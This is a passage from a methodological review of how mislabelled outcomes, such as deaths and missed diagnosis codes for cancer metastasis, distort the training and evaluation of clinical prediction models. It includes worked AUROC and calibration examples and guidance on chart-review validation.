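The gap was widest for older patients at high risk. Among those aged 70 or over, the tenth of patients with the highest predictions had an average predicted risk of 89%, but 52% developed kidney failure. Ramspek and colleagues warn that such overestimates could lead doctors to prepare patients for dialysis unnecessarily, including by operating on their blood vessels. The C-index barely changed (0.829 with censoring and 0.814 without), so a study that reported only how well the equation ranks patients would not have revealed the problem. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (2024) advises researchers to account for competing events whenever they evaluate predictions meant for real-world use.

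Competing-event analysis does not always need a special model. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of regression models for static and dynamic prediction*, predicted bloodstream infections within seven days for 30,862 periods of catheter use at a Belgian hospital, with death, discharge and catheter removal as competing events. They counted these events as negatives for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no labels, which had an AUROC of 0.706 and an average prediction that almost exactly matched the observed risk. They censored the events for Cox regression, a standard model for the time until an event, which had an AUROC of only 0.649 to 0.656 and predicted about 1.7 times the observed risk. Models designed for competing events had AUROCs of 0.705 to 0.721.

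Counting deaths as negatives worked here because the hospital knew every patient's outcome for the full seven days. With complete follow-up over a fixed period, the share of positive labels is the cumulative incidence. In a companion machine-learning study, *Comparison of static and dynamic random forests models for EHR data*, Albu, Gao and colleagues (2024) likewise found that complex models did little better than a yes-or-no model. If some patients are lost to follow-up, researchers need a method that censors them but not patients who die.

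One such method models the rate of metastasis and the rate of death separately and then combines them. The model for metastasis can censor deaths because it describes only patients who are still alive, but converting its rate into a risk without the model for death is a mistake. Another method, Fine-Gray regression, models the cumulative incidence directly.

A patient's predicted cumulative incidence can be low because the patient is likely to die before the outcome occurs. For example, an 88-year-old with severe heart failure may have a lower five-year risk of metastasis than a healthy 60-year-old with the same tumour, even though age and heart failure do not protect against metastasis. A clinician who saw only this risk could wrongly find it reassuring.

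None of these methods corrects for the 90 missing codes. The analysis correctly estimates the risk of a *coded* metastasis at 30%, but the risk of metastasis itself is 39%.

### Composite outcomes

A composite outcome occurs if any one of several events occurs. A common one in cancer research is progression-free survival, the time until the disease progresses or the patient dies of any cause, whichever comes first. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* (2024) explains that composites are simple and reduce the number of patients a trial needs. Using them in a trial assumes that the treatment affects all the component events in the same direction.

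In the 1,000-patient example, all 500 positive labels are correct if the researchers define the outcome as "metastasis or death", but 110 of them are false if the researchers call it "metastasis". A composite outcome is therefore better than counting deaths as metastases, provided that the paper and the model's users call it "metastasis or death".

The composite can still hide what the model is good at. Of its 500 events, 200 are deaths without a code. Suppose a model relies mainly on age and frailty and separates these deaths from the 500 survivors with an AUROC of 0.90, but separates the coded metastases from them with an AUROC of only 0.60. Each group contributes in proportion to its size, so the reported AUROC is

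0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.72.

The model would appear moderately good at predicting "progression", although most of its accuracy would come from predicting death. This is most likely when patients are old, follow-up is long or the cancer seldom returns. In *Survival endpoints in colorectal cancer* (2011), where the patients' median age was 73, death from causes other than cancer was among the most frequent events after treatment intended to cure. A model that predicts disease-free survival in such patients would partly reflect their general health.

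Deaths can also make up a large share of the events in advanced cancer. *Clinical Risk Models, Inflammatory–Nutritional Indices and a Neural-Network Survival Model* (2026), a study of metastatic kidney cancer, counted 22 deaths without documented progression as events, or 22.9% of its patients. Doctors scanned patients about every three months, so some of the 22 may have progressed and died between scans.

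### What the cause of death can add

Researchers can use death certificates to divide the 200 uncoded deaths. If a certificate lists liver metastases among the conditions that led to the death, the patient had metastasis. Researchers need all the listed conditions because the underlying cause may be given only as colon cancer. The certificate does not date the metastasis, so if the patient died after the prediction period, it may remain unclear whether the metastasis appeared within that period.

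Some registries directly record whether a patient who died had the outcome. According to *Are 90% of deaths from cancer caused by metastases?* (2019), Norwegian registries show whether a patient who died of cancer had metastasis, found either in life or at autopsy. Death records can also support a diagnosis that was coded only once. *Adherence to adjuvant endocrine therapy including GnRH-analogues and survival* (2025), a Swedish breast cancer study, normally required two metastasis codes, but accepted one if the patient had no other cancer and either died within a year of the code or died of breast cancer. This exception keeps severe cases that a strict two-code rule would exclude.

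The cause of death on a certificate is often wrong. *Misclassification of causes of death among a small all-autopsied group* (McComish, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared death certificates with autopsy reports for 268 former workers at American nuclear facilities. The two sources agreed on the broad ICD-10 chapter of the underlying cause, such as cancer or circulatory disease, in 74.6% of cases. Certificates gave another cause for 11 of the 83 deaths (13.3%) that autopsies attributed to cancer, and autopsies found another cause for 8 of the 80 deaths certified as cancer.

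Certificates completed without the autopsy findings missed 21.9% of cancer deaths (7 of 32). This figure is closer to ordinary practice, where autopsies are rare, but it is based on few deaths. Nearly all the workers were white men, and some had died as early as 1969. The comparison also understates errors in cancer type, because a colon cancer death certified as lung cancer counted as a match.

Many death certificates say little useful about the cause of death. In *Completing Death Certificates in Hospital Setting* (2025), a study of 517 certificates from three Dutch hospitals, 11% gave a cause such as "no circulation" or "no breathing". *Place and cause of death among people with chronic neurological diseases* (2026) reports the same problem in Munich, where many certificates listed only a final event such as heart and lung failure.

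Any label based on the certified cause will contain these errors. Suppose cancer caused 90% of the deaths among the 90 uncoded patients with metastasis and 72% among the 110 without it, as in the study of older adults. That makes 160 cancer deaths. If certificates miss 21.9% of them and wrongly attribute 2.4% of the other deaths to cancer, only about 126 deaths will be recorded as cancer deaths.

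Now suppose the researchers count an uncoded death as a metastasis whenever the death certificate lists cancer as the cause. They correctly label about 63 of the 90 patients with metastasis but wrongly label about 63 of the 110 without it. That makes about 90 wrong labels, as many as if they had counted every uncoded death as negative. Perfectly accurate certificates would still leave about 88 errors, because many patients in this calculation died of a cancer that had not spread. The rule would make fewer errors for a cancer that seldom kills without spreading.

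### Choosing a rule and reporting the alternatives

The choice of label should depend on the decision the model is meant to support. Martin, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *A decision-analytical perspective on incorporating multiple outcomes*, recommend weighting the risk of each outcome by how much it matters to the patient. If a high score would lead to an extra scan for metastasis, the clinician needs to see the risk of metastasis separately from the risk of death from heart failure, because the second risk is no reason to order the scan. A composite outcome is suitable only if the decision would be the same whichever event occurred, and Martin and colleagues advise caution even then.

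| Method | Question it answers | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Competing event | How many patients will get a metastasis code, given that some will die first? | 30% |
| Censoring deaths | How many would get a code if nobody died first and the dead had the survivors' risk? | 35% |
| Exclusion | How many get a code among those who do not die uncoded? | 37.5% |
| Composite | How many will get a code or die? | 50% |

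Most models that predict metastasis should treat death as a competing event. When follow-up is complete over a fixed period, a yes-or-no label that counts patients who die without a metastasis code as negative gives the same risk and is simpler. Researchers should count these deaths as metastases only if they have evidence that nearly all such patients had metastasis. *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) similarly allows researchers to count a treatment as the outcome, as when a procedure to open a blocked artery has very likely prevented an imminent heart attack. Excluding patients who die without a metastasis code is best kept for a secondary analysis.

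A paper should report the numbers of coded events, uncoded deaths and event-free survivors, whatever labelling rule it uses. *Interpretation of CVD risk predictions in clinical practice* (2019) recommends the same breakdown for composite outcomes in heart disease. Researchers can also analyse the same patients in several ways. *Peripheral immune-inflammatory markers associated with intracranial progression-free survival after Gamma Knife radiosurgery* (2026) studied patients whose lung cancer had spread to the brain. It first combined 67 progressions and 22 deaths into one outcome of 89 events, then analysed the progressions with the deaths as competing events.

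For a metastasis label, the most useful comparison is between counting all uncoded deaths as negative and counting them all as positive, retraining and retesting the model each time. In the example, the true risk must lie between the two results, 30% and 50%. The true AUROC may not lie between its two results. It could be higher than both if the patients who died with metastasis had high scores and those who died without it had low ones. When the two analyses favour different models, researchers need to find out which of the patients who died had metastasis. At half an hour per chart, reading all 200 records would take 100 hours.

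## What label errors do to reported accuracy

Any labelling rule will get some labels wrong, so a study that tests its model against those labels reports an accuracy that differs from the true one. If the errors are unrelated to the model's score, the model looks worse than it is. If errors are more common at certain scores, the model can look worse or better than it is, and even a useless model can seem to predict the outcome.

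*Corrected ROC analysis for misclassified binary outcomes* (Zawistowski, Sussman and colleagues, 2017) and *Evaluating risk-prediction models using data from electronic health records* (Wang, Shaw and colleagues, 2016) examined both situations for models trained on hospital records.

### Errors unrelated to the score

In the simpler situation, patients whose metastases the codes miss have the same spread of scores as patients whose metastases the codes find, and patients with a false code have the same spread as everyone else without metastasis. Missed metastases can still be much more common than false codes.

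The AUROC compares pairs of one positive and one negative patient. When codes decide who is positive, some of these pairs include a mislabeled patient. In the Medicare test of prostate cancer codes, the label PPV was 78.1% and the label NPV was 96.8%, so 21.9% of patients labeled positive did not have metastasis and 3.2% of those labeled negative did.

| Patient with a positive label | Patient with a negative label | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
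|---|---|---|---|
| Has metastasis | No metastasis | 0.781 × 0.968 = 75.6% | 0.85 |
| Has metastasis | Has metastasis | 0.781 × 0.032 = 2.5% | 0.50 |
| No metastasis | No metastasis | 0.219 × 0.968 = 21.2% | 0.50 |
| No metastasis | Has metastasis | 0.219 × 0.032 = 0.7% | 0.15 |

In the second and third rows, both patients have the same true status, so their order is a coin toss. In the last row the labels are the wrong way round, and every pair that the model ranks correctly counts as a mistake. The reported AUROC is the average over all pairs:

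0.756 × 0.85 + 0.025 × 0.50 + 0.212 × 0.50 + 0.007 × 0.15 = 0.76.

The general formula follows from asking how far each row moves the result from 0.5. The two middle rows contribute nothing. The first contributes PPV × NPV × (true AUROC − 0.5), and the last subtracts (1 − PPV) × (1 − NPV) × (true AUROC − 0.5). The difference between the two products simplifies to PPV + NPV − 1, so

reported AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (PPV + NPV − 1).

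Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) prove this formula in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* and credit Menon and colleagues with an equivalent one from 2015. With the Medicare figures, the multiplier is 0.781 + 0.968 − 1 = 0.749, so the formula gives 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.749 = 0.76, as before.

A perfect model would have an AUROC of only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.749 = 0.87 against these labels. If a study with labels of this quality reports an AUROC of 0.95, and chance cannot explain the excess, the label errors must be related to the model's score.

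The label's PPV and the error in reported accuracy both depend on how common the event is. In the next table, label sensitivity stays at 68.9% and specificity at 98.0%, as in the Medicare study, and only the share of patients with metastasis changes.

| Patients with metastasis | Label PPV | Label NPV | Multiplier | Reported AUROC if the true one is 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 99.7% | 0.25 | 0.59 |
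| 5% | 64% | 98.4% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 79% | 96.6% | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 30% | 94% | 88.0% | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The same model can therefore seem to fail at a hospital where metastasis is rare, even if coding there is just as accurate. In an extreme case, the labels for breast cancer patients at Geisinger had a PPV of only 14%. The multiplier there is about 0.13, so a model with a true AUROC of 0.85 would have a measured AUROC of 0.54.

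Zawistowski and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where they knew every patient's true outcome. In each of 500 runs per setting, they simulated 5,000 training and 5,000 test patients and switched some of the labels at random. For a rare event, switching 5% of the positives and 5% of the negatives lowered the average AUROC from 0.758 to 0.560. Their settings imply that about 1.6% of patients had the event, and the formula also gives 0.56 for that rate.

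False positives caused most of the drop in AUROC. When the researchers switched 20% of the positives instead of 5%, the AUROC fell only slightly further, to 0.552, but it fell to 0.517 when they switched 20% of the negatives instead. Negatives so outnumber positives that even a small error rate among them produces more false positives than there are true positives. For a more common event, 5% errors of each kind lowered the AUROC only from 0.743 to 0.704.

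### Two tests on hospital records

Zawistowski and colleagues built a model to predict which of 1,037,428 older patients in the American veterans' health system would have a hospital stay within three years. The system has its own hospitals, and its records showed a stay for 12.6% of the patients. Adding Medicare's records of stays elsewhere raised the share to 30.9%, so the original labels had missed about 59% of the patients with a stay. The AUROC was 0.669 when the team trained and tested the model on outcomes from both sources, and 0.592 when it used only the health system's records.

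The formula accounts for less than half of this drop. The team assumed that every recorded stay was real, which makes the label PPV 100%. The label NPV is 79%, so the formula predicts a reported AUROC of 0.63. The rest of the drop suggests that the errors were related to the score, and the team found signs that the chance of a missing stay varied with patients' characteristics.

Wang, Shaw and colleagues studied 30-day readmission among 4,548 heart failure patients discharged from the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals. Of the 1,143 patients who were readmitted, 29% went to a different hospital in the state. Missing these readmissions made the models look less accurate. If the errors were unrelated to the score, the formula gives a multiplier of 0.91, which suggests a modest effect.

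### Comparing two models

Unrelated errors shrink the distance between each model's AUROC and 0.5 by the same proportion, so the better of two models still has the higher AUROC. With the Medicare figures, a true difference of 0.05 between two AUROCs appears as 0.037. A study of ordinary size can therefore miss a real improvement.

Outside medicine, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten popular machine learning test sets. Correcting or removing the wrong labels did not change how the models ranked. This is reassuring only for errors that affect all the models alike. In simulations by Wang, Shaw and colleagues, where the chance of a missed event depended on the predictors, the estimated benefit of a better model was also wrong, sometimes too large and sometimes too small.

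### What happens to predicted risks

Calibration also suffers when the errors are unrelated to the score. Take a group of patients whose true risk of metastasis is *r*. The codes find some of those who develop it, in proportion to the label sensitivity, and wrongly mark some of the others. The share of the group with a positive label is

labelled risk = label sensitivity × *r* + (1 − label specificity) × (1 − *r*).

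Zawistowski and colleagues start their analysis from the same relationship. With the Medicare sensitivity of 0.689 and specificity of 0.98, a true risk of 50% becomes

0.689 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.35.

Patients with a true metastasis risk of 1% have a 2.7% chance of getting a code for it (0.689 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.027). Out of 1,000 such patients, about 7 of the 10 with metastasis get a code, but so do about 20 of the 990 without it.

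| True risk | Labelled risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 6% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 80% | 56% |

The labels make risks below 6% appear higher than they are and risks above 6% appear lower. As with missed deaths, a model that has learned the labelled risks will pass a calibration test against the same labels, and a model that predicts the true risks will fail it.

The average predicted risk is a poor check of a model's accuracy. In the Medicare study, missed and false cases partly cancelled out, so a model that matched the codes would be nearly right on average but would predict a 56% risk for a patient whose true risk was 80%.

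*Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* shows how much the choice of label can matter. The researchers used Dutch general practice records to follow 89,491 patients for a median of eight years and predict a first serious cardiovascular event. They defined events by diagnosis and medication codes together, then built another version of the model using diagnosis codes alone. That version systematically underestimated risk, with a calibration intercept of 0.84, where 0 would mean no overall error. Leaving out patients with missing data instead led the model to overestimate risk, with an intercept of −0.52. Because the combined definition was also a label and not a reference standard, the 0.84 reflects disagreement between two labels, and the true error could be larger or smaller.

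### Errors that follow the score

Both formulas fail when the errors are score-dependent, meaning that the chance of a wrong label varies with the factors that affect the model's score. Frequent contact with the hospital is a likely cause. A patient who comes in every month has more scans, more notes and more chances for someone to enter a code, and many models also use the number of visits and tests as inputs.

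Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cancer patients and sees half often and half rarely. In each half, 20% have metastasis. Among the patients with metastasis, 90% of those seen often have a code for it in their records, but only 40% of those seen rarely do. No patient without metastasis has the code.

| | Seen often | Seen rarely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have metastasis | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Positive label | 90 | 40 | 130 |
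| Negative label | 410 | 460 | 870 |

A score based only on contact would give a 1 to every patient seen often and a 0 to every other patient. Metastasis is equally common in both halves, so the score's true AUROC is 0.50.

Against the codes there are 130 × 870 = 113,100 pairs. In 90 × 460 = 41,400 of them, the positive patient is seen often and the negative one rarely, so the score ranks the pair correctly. In 40 × 410 = 16,400 it ranks the pair wrongly. The other 55,300 pairs are ties, which count as half:

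(41,400 + 27,650) / 113,100 = 0.61.

A study would therefore report an AUROC of 0.61 for a score that predicts who will get a diagnosis code but contains no information about metastasis.

The same problem can distort the choice between two useful models. Suppose a blood test flags 60% of patients with metastasis and 20% of those without it, in both halves. Its true AUROC is 0.70, and its AUROC against the codes is 0.68. A second model uses the same test but ranks patients with the same result by how often the hospital sees them. Visit frequency doesn't help identify metastasis here, so the true AUROC is still 0.70, but the AUROC against the codes rises to 0.73. Researchers who compared the two models on these labels would conclude that visit frequency improves the prediction of metastasis.

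Score-dependent errors can also make a model look worse. This happens if the codes mostly miss the patients with the highest scores, for example because the sickest patients move to a specialist centre or die before anyone enters a code. Zawistowski and colleagues simulated both underestimates and overestimates for a model with a true AUROC of about 0.74. When missed events were most common among high-risk patients and false events among low-risk patients, the reported AUROC was 0.179 too low. With the pattern reversed, it was 0.054 too high. They describe both simulations as extreme and consider underestimates more common.

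Real hospital data can contain both patterns, along with the inflation that late codes cause when the diagnosis precedes the prediction date, so the direction of the total error is hard to guess. In the Medicare study, wrong labels were more common in some groups of men than in others, so label errors would probably be related to the scores of a model that uses age or anything that varies with race or income.

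### Patients whom nobody tests

Doctors cannot record a metastasis that no one has looked for. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines the common practice of giving untested patients a negative label. Many sepsis models use such labels because the definition of sepsis relies on laboratory results. Researchers accept the practice because a model trained only on tested patients might not apply to untested ones.

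Chang and colleagues use "undertesting" to mean that doctors test one group less than another group with the same risk. They worked out when this makes a model less accurate for one group than for the other, assuming that the tests are always right. If the two groups have the same characteristics and the same risks, the model cannot distinguish them, so it is equally accurate for both. If their characteristics differ but patients with the same characteristics have the same risk, undertesting the lower-risk group creates no gap in accuracy under some further simplifying assumptions, but undertesting the higher-risk group can create one. A gap can also arise when the same symptoms indicate different risks in different groups, as they may for heart disease in women and men.

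In the contact example, suppose the model's inputs include how often the hospital sees each patient. Trained on the codes, the model would predict a risk of 18% for patients seen often and 8% for patients seen rarely, though the true risk is 20% for both. If the hospital offers a scan to everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, only the patients seen often will get one. The scans will find more metastases among them, and the next round of training data will contain an even larger difference. Chang and colleagues warn of this kind of feedback loop. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) similarly argue in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that algorithms can reproduce and magnify existing errors because health data measure both outcomes and predictors imperfectly.

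### Why testing on more of the same data does not help

Testing on held-out patients cannot detect any of these errors if the test labels come from the same codes. The contact score would get about 0.61 in a random fifth of the patients, as it does in the whole cohort.

Cross-validation has the same limitation. Researchers divide the cohort into parts, often five, train the model on all but one, and test it on the remaining part. They repeat this until each part has served as the test set. This shows whether the model's accuracy depends on which patients were in the training data. But every part has the same kind of label errors, so the results are all wrong in the same way.

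Adding patients makes the result more precise but doesn't remove the error. With a million patients, the confidence interval around 0.61 would be very narrow and would exclude the true value of 0.50. Testing the model at a second hospital helps only if the errors there follow a different pattern. If the second hospital also codes more metastases in patients it sees often, the contact score will appear to pass an independent test. Researchers can detect the problem only by finding out what happened to at least some of the patients.

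### Sensitivity, false alarms and alert thresholds

Hospitals usually turn a model's score into an alert, so they also want to know how many cases the alert catches and how many alerts are false. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and 920 of them have metastasis, the same share as in the Medicare study. The model flags 80% of the patients with metastasis and 10% of the others, producing 736 + 908 = 1,644 alerts. Assume the diagnosis codes are as sensitive and specific as in that study, and that their errors are unrelated to the model's score.

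| Property of the model | True value | Value measured against the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 64% |
| Specificity | 90% | 88% |
| PPV (share of alerts that are correct) | 45% | 32% |

The model's PPV falls by more than a quarter. Of the 736 flagged patients who have metastasis, about 229 have no code for it, so the study counts their alerts as false alarms. A hospital might reject the model because two thirds of its alerts seem to be wrong, when 55% are.

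The model's sensitivity drops because some patients with a positive label do not have metastasis, and the model rightly leaves most of them alone. Jain and colleagues give the general relationship:

measured sensitivity = label PPV × true sensitivity + (1 − label PPV) × the model's false-positive rate.

This makes it risky to choose an alert threshold by its measured sensitivity. Suppose the hospital wants the model to catch 90% of cases, and the label PPV is 78.1%. A threshold that catches every real metastasis has a measured sensitivity of 78.1% plus 21.9% of the false-positive rate. To reach a measured 90%, the model must also flag at least 54% of patients without metastasis, because some of them are wrongly coded as having it.

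Label errors affect thresholds based on predicted risk differently. If doctors agree that a 20% risk justifies a scan, and the model has learned the labelled risks, its prediction reaches 20% only when the true risk is 27%. Patients with true risks between 20% and 27% miss a scan the doctors intended them to have. At the low end, predicted risks are too high instead. Because 2% of patients without metastasis have a code for it, no labelled risk is below 2%, and an alert at 2% would go off for practically everyone.

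A hospital avoids these threshold problems if it has room for a fixed number of scans and offers them to the patients with the highest scores. The order of the patients can still be right if the label errors are unrelated to the score, but the wrong patients may rank highest if the errors depend on how much contact patients have with the hospital.

### What label errors mean for one patient

Even if researchers know how many labels are wrong, they usually do not know which ones. In the Medicare study, about 66,950 men had no metastasis code, but about 2,080 of them had metastasis. A correction can adjust the study's overall results for these missed cases without identifying any of the men.

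Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues examined how label errors affect individuals in *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (2025). They took five clinical data sets, including one of 62,916 lung cancer patients, and treated the original labels as true. They then switched 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative and trained two types of model on the altered data. They called a prediction "regretful" if it was right according to the altered label but wrong according to the original, or the reverse.

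In ordinary training, this happens exactly when the patient's label is wrong. About half of the patients in each data set were positive, so switching 5% of the positives to negative made about 2.5% of all labels wrong. But any patient with a negative label could have been one of those switched, and more than 52% of the patients in every data set had a negative label. The researchers call this a "lottery of mistakes".

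In the lung cancer results with 40% of the positives switched, 30.0% of the simpler type of model's predictions looked wrong against the faulty labels, but 43.0% were actually wrong. These figures imply that about 16% of all patients had a prediction that looked right but was wrong. Some of these patients had cancer but were predicted not to, and a doctor would have had no reason to doubt the prediction from the data.

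Nagaraj and colleagues also tried a training method that accounts for a known rate of label errors. In a data set for predicting death, it reduced the share of wrong predictions from 33.2% to 19.4%. The share of regretful predictions stayed at 19.5% because the better model did not reveal which labels were wrong. The method still avoided many wrong predictions, but faulty labels limit what anyone can learn about a particular patient.

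One method for handling label errors is to withhold the most doubtful predictions. It creates many plausible corrected versions of the labels, trains a model on each and checks how often a patient's prediction differs from the corrected label. In a test with 20% of the positive labels switched to negative, researchers withheld 40% of the predictions. The error rate for the rest was 6.6% lower than when they withheld predictions based on the model's own confidence. The method requires a good estimate of how often, and for whom, the labels are wrong. If coding is less accurate for patients who rarely visit the hospital and the researchers assume equal error rates, the method will withhold the wrong predictions.

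### Can large models tolerate wrong labels?

Researchers sometimes defend noisy labels on the grounds that a model trained on enough data can still learn the real pattern. *Precision diagnostics in transplanted organs using microarray-assessed gene expression* makes this argument for models that diagnose rejection from a tissue sample. Such a model learns what is typical of the samples with each label, so if only a minority of labels are wrong, its diagnoses can be more reliable than the labels. The paper adds that this works only up to a point, which depends on the share of wrong labels, the number of samples and how strongly gene activity is related to the disease.

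The calibration formula implies that a higher true risk always means a higher labelled risk, as long as label sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1 and are the same for all patients. A model that learns the labelled risks perfectly will therefore rank patients correctly by true risk, even though its risk estimates are wrong. But label errors weaken the relationship between predictors and outcome, so the model needs more patients to learn it.

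The effect of label errors also depends on how the model is trained. Training adjusts a model to reduce a penalty for wrong answers. In *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) studied symmetric penalties, where the penalties for a score and its opposite always add up to the same amount. They proved that when a model is trained to maximise its AUROC with such a penalty, the same model is best for the faulty labels and the true ones, because the errors only shrink the differences between models' average penalties and add the same constant to each.

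With other penalties, including the one used in logistic regression, the best model for the faulty labels may differ from the best model for the true ones. The symmetric penalties performed better in experiments by Charoenphakdee and colleagues, but a model trained with them does not provide probabilities, so a doctor cannot tell from its score whether a patient's risk is 5% or 25%. The proof also requires that the errors be unrelated to the inputs among patients with the same true status.

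In *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems*, Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024) reviewed 60 papers from 2016 to 2023, most of them about medical images. Most studies found that wrong labels did substantial harm when nobody dealt with them, although some researchers had argued that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, withstands such errors. In one study, adding 10% wrong labels greatly increased the model's errors on new cases. In another, switching 2% of the labels at random significantly reduced accuracy on chest X-rays. The harm was greatest with small data sets.

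Wei and colleagues note that researchers rarely simulate label errors that depend on a patient's characteristics. Most tests of whether models tolerate label errors therefore use errors that are easier to tolerate. Using a larger model does not correct for errors that depend on patient characteristics. If diagnosis codes miss more metastases in patients whom the hospital rarely sees, that pattern is consistent in the training data, and a more powerful model can learn it more accurately.

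Label errors in the evaluation data can make a well-trained model look less accurate than it is. Even a perfect model would score only 0.87 against the Medicare labels. Zawistowski and colleagues showed the same effect in a simulation, using a model whose training fully accounted for the label errors. The true AUROC was 0.741, but the model scored about 0.61 against the faulty labels, practically the same as a model trained without correction.

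Experiments that show tolerance of label errors usually avoid this problem by design. The researchers add errors to the training labels and keep the original labels for the test, or they have experts label the test patients. A hospital that has only diagnosis codes can do neither. Wei and colleagues recommend testing on verified outcomes whenever possible and consider a clean test set crucial even in studies that are not mainly about label errors.

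## Checking labels by chart review and correcting the results

Researchers can estimate how accurate the labels are in a cohort of thousands by reading a few hundred charts, if they choose the charts at random and account for how they chose them. They can then use the results to correct the model's reported accuracy, although the correction depends on assumptions about the errors.

### Writing the review protocol

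The researchers first write a protocol that readers follow for every chart. For a metastasis label, the protocol specifies which findings count as proof, whether cancer in nearby lymph nodes counts, which period to cover and how to date the event. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) studied breast cancer recurrence in patients at Duke University's hospitals. Their readers accepted a recurrence if an oncologist or surgeon had documented it in a clinic note. They dated it from the biopsy, or from the scan if there was no biopsy.

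Chart reviewers need to record dates as well as outcomes. In *New method for determining breast cancer recurrence-free survival*, an algorithm found 94.2% of the recurrences among 598 patients, but only 64.5% of its dates fell within three months of the date in the chart. Old diagnoses that remain in the record can also look current, which partly explains why chart reviewers in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* agreed with only 58% of recorded seizures and 66% of recorded fainting episodes.

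The end of each patient's follow-up also matters, because a chart that stops in month 9 cannot show whether the patient was free of metastasis in month 18. At Duke, a patient without a recorded recurrence counted as recurrence-free at three years only if the chart covered all three years.

Some charts remain unclear after careful reading. In *Establishment of reliable identification algorithms for acute heart failure*, reviewers put such patients in a "suspected" category. The researchers counted them as non-cases in the main analysis and as cases in a second one. Comparing the two analyses shows how much the result depends on how these patients are classified.

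A small pilot helps find gaps in the protocol. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (2025) studied general health in 1,000 patients. The researchers had money to review 100 charts and began with four charts. They soon found that their form had no option for values that were in the extracted data but that readers could not find in the chart. They revised the protocol and measured agreement among their four readers before continuing.

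At least two people should read each chart, or a random sample of the charts, without seeing the label, the model's score or each other's answers. A third person can settle disagreements. Percent agreement is a poor measure when the event is rare. For example, if two readers each find metastases in 2 of 150 charts but agree on only one of those charts, they give the same answer for 148 charts (98.7%). Their kappa is only 0.49, because they disagree about two of the three patients whom either considered a case.

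### Choosing charts and weighting the counts

Suppose a cohort has 3,000 patients, of whom 150 have a metastasis code. Reviewers read the charts of all 150 and confirm metastasis in 80. They also read the charts of 150 patients chosen at random from the 2,850 without a code and find metastasis in 2.

| Label | Charts reviewed | Cases found | Patients each chart represents | Estimated cases in the cohort |
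|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 150 of 150 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Negative | 150 of 2,850 | 2 | 19 | 38 |

Each negative chart represents 2,850 / 150 = 19 patients, so the codes missed an estimated 2 × 19 = 38 cases. The label sensitivity is

80 / (80 + 38) = 68%.

Without weights, the researchers would calculate a label sensitivity of 80 / (80 + 2) = 98%. This is far too high because they read every chart in the group with outcome codes but only one in 19 in the group without them. The unweighted label specificity would be too low, at 148 / 218 = 68% instead of 2,812 / 2,882 = 98%. The label PPV (53%) and NPV (98.7%) need no weights because each describes only one of the two groups.

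Published validations can contain this mistake. In the study with the seizures and fainting episodes, reviewers read the charts of 250 patients with a recorded cardiac event or related problem and 100 without one. The paper reports a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 57%, which match the unweighted counts (175/177 and 98/173). If 10% of all the patients had such a record, the same chart findings would give a sensitivity of about 80% and a specificity of about 97%.

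When there are too many positives to review, researchers can take a random sample of them as well. If they read 150 of 600, each chart represents four patients and gets a weight of four. Any later analysis of the reviewed patients should also use the weights. In *Evaluation of algorithms using automated health plan data*, researchers reviewed the charts of 600 people with breast cancer and weighted each person by the inverse of their chance of selection when analysing risk factors for recurrence.

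Weighting requires a known chance of selection for every patient, so it may not suit charts already reviewed for another purpose, even though using them would save a new review. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) explains that a standard correction for faulty outcomes assumes a simple random sample, and looks for alternatives for a study whose verified patients were not chosen that way. If doctors refer puzzling cases for review, for example, the error rate among those patients will probably be higher than in the whole cohort.

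### How many charts to read

The estimate of 68% depends on the two missed cases found in the sample of 150 charts. With one missed case it would be 81%, and with three it would be 58%. The exact 95% confidence interval for 2 cases in 150 charts corresponds to between about 5 and 135 missed cases in the cohort, or a label sensitivity of 37% to 95%. A hospital could not tell from this review whether its codes miss most metastases or very few.

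Reading more negative charts narrows the interval slowly. The next table uses an approximate formula from Tang and colleagues, which gives an interval of 35% to 89% for the original sample. The table assumes that missed cases are found at the same rate in larger samples and that each chart takes half an hour to read, as in the COVID-19 study by Oelsner and colleagues.

| Negative charts reviewed | Missed cases found | 95% interval for label sensitivity | Reading time, including the 150 positives |
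|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2 | 35% to 89% | 150 hours |
| 300 | 4 | 46% to 84% | 225 hours |
| 600 | 8 | 53% to 80% | 375 hours |
| 1,200 | 16 | 59% to 75% | 675 hours |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many negative charts. A second reader for every chart would double the hours.

The codes may have missed many cases even if a sample of negative charts contains none. If they had missed 38 cases, a random sample of 150 negative charts would contain none of them about 13% of the time. The exact upper limit given by Tang and colleagues would allow 67 missed cases here, which would mean a label sensitivity of only 54%.

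Researchers can plan the sample by deciding how wide an interval they can accept. They also need a guess at the number of missed cases. They can take this from earlier studies or, if the labeling algorithm produces probabilities, add up the probabilities among the negatives.

### The Duke study of breast cancer recurrence

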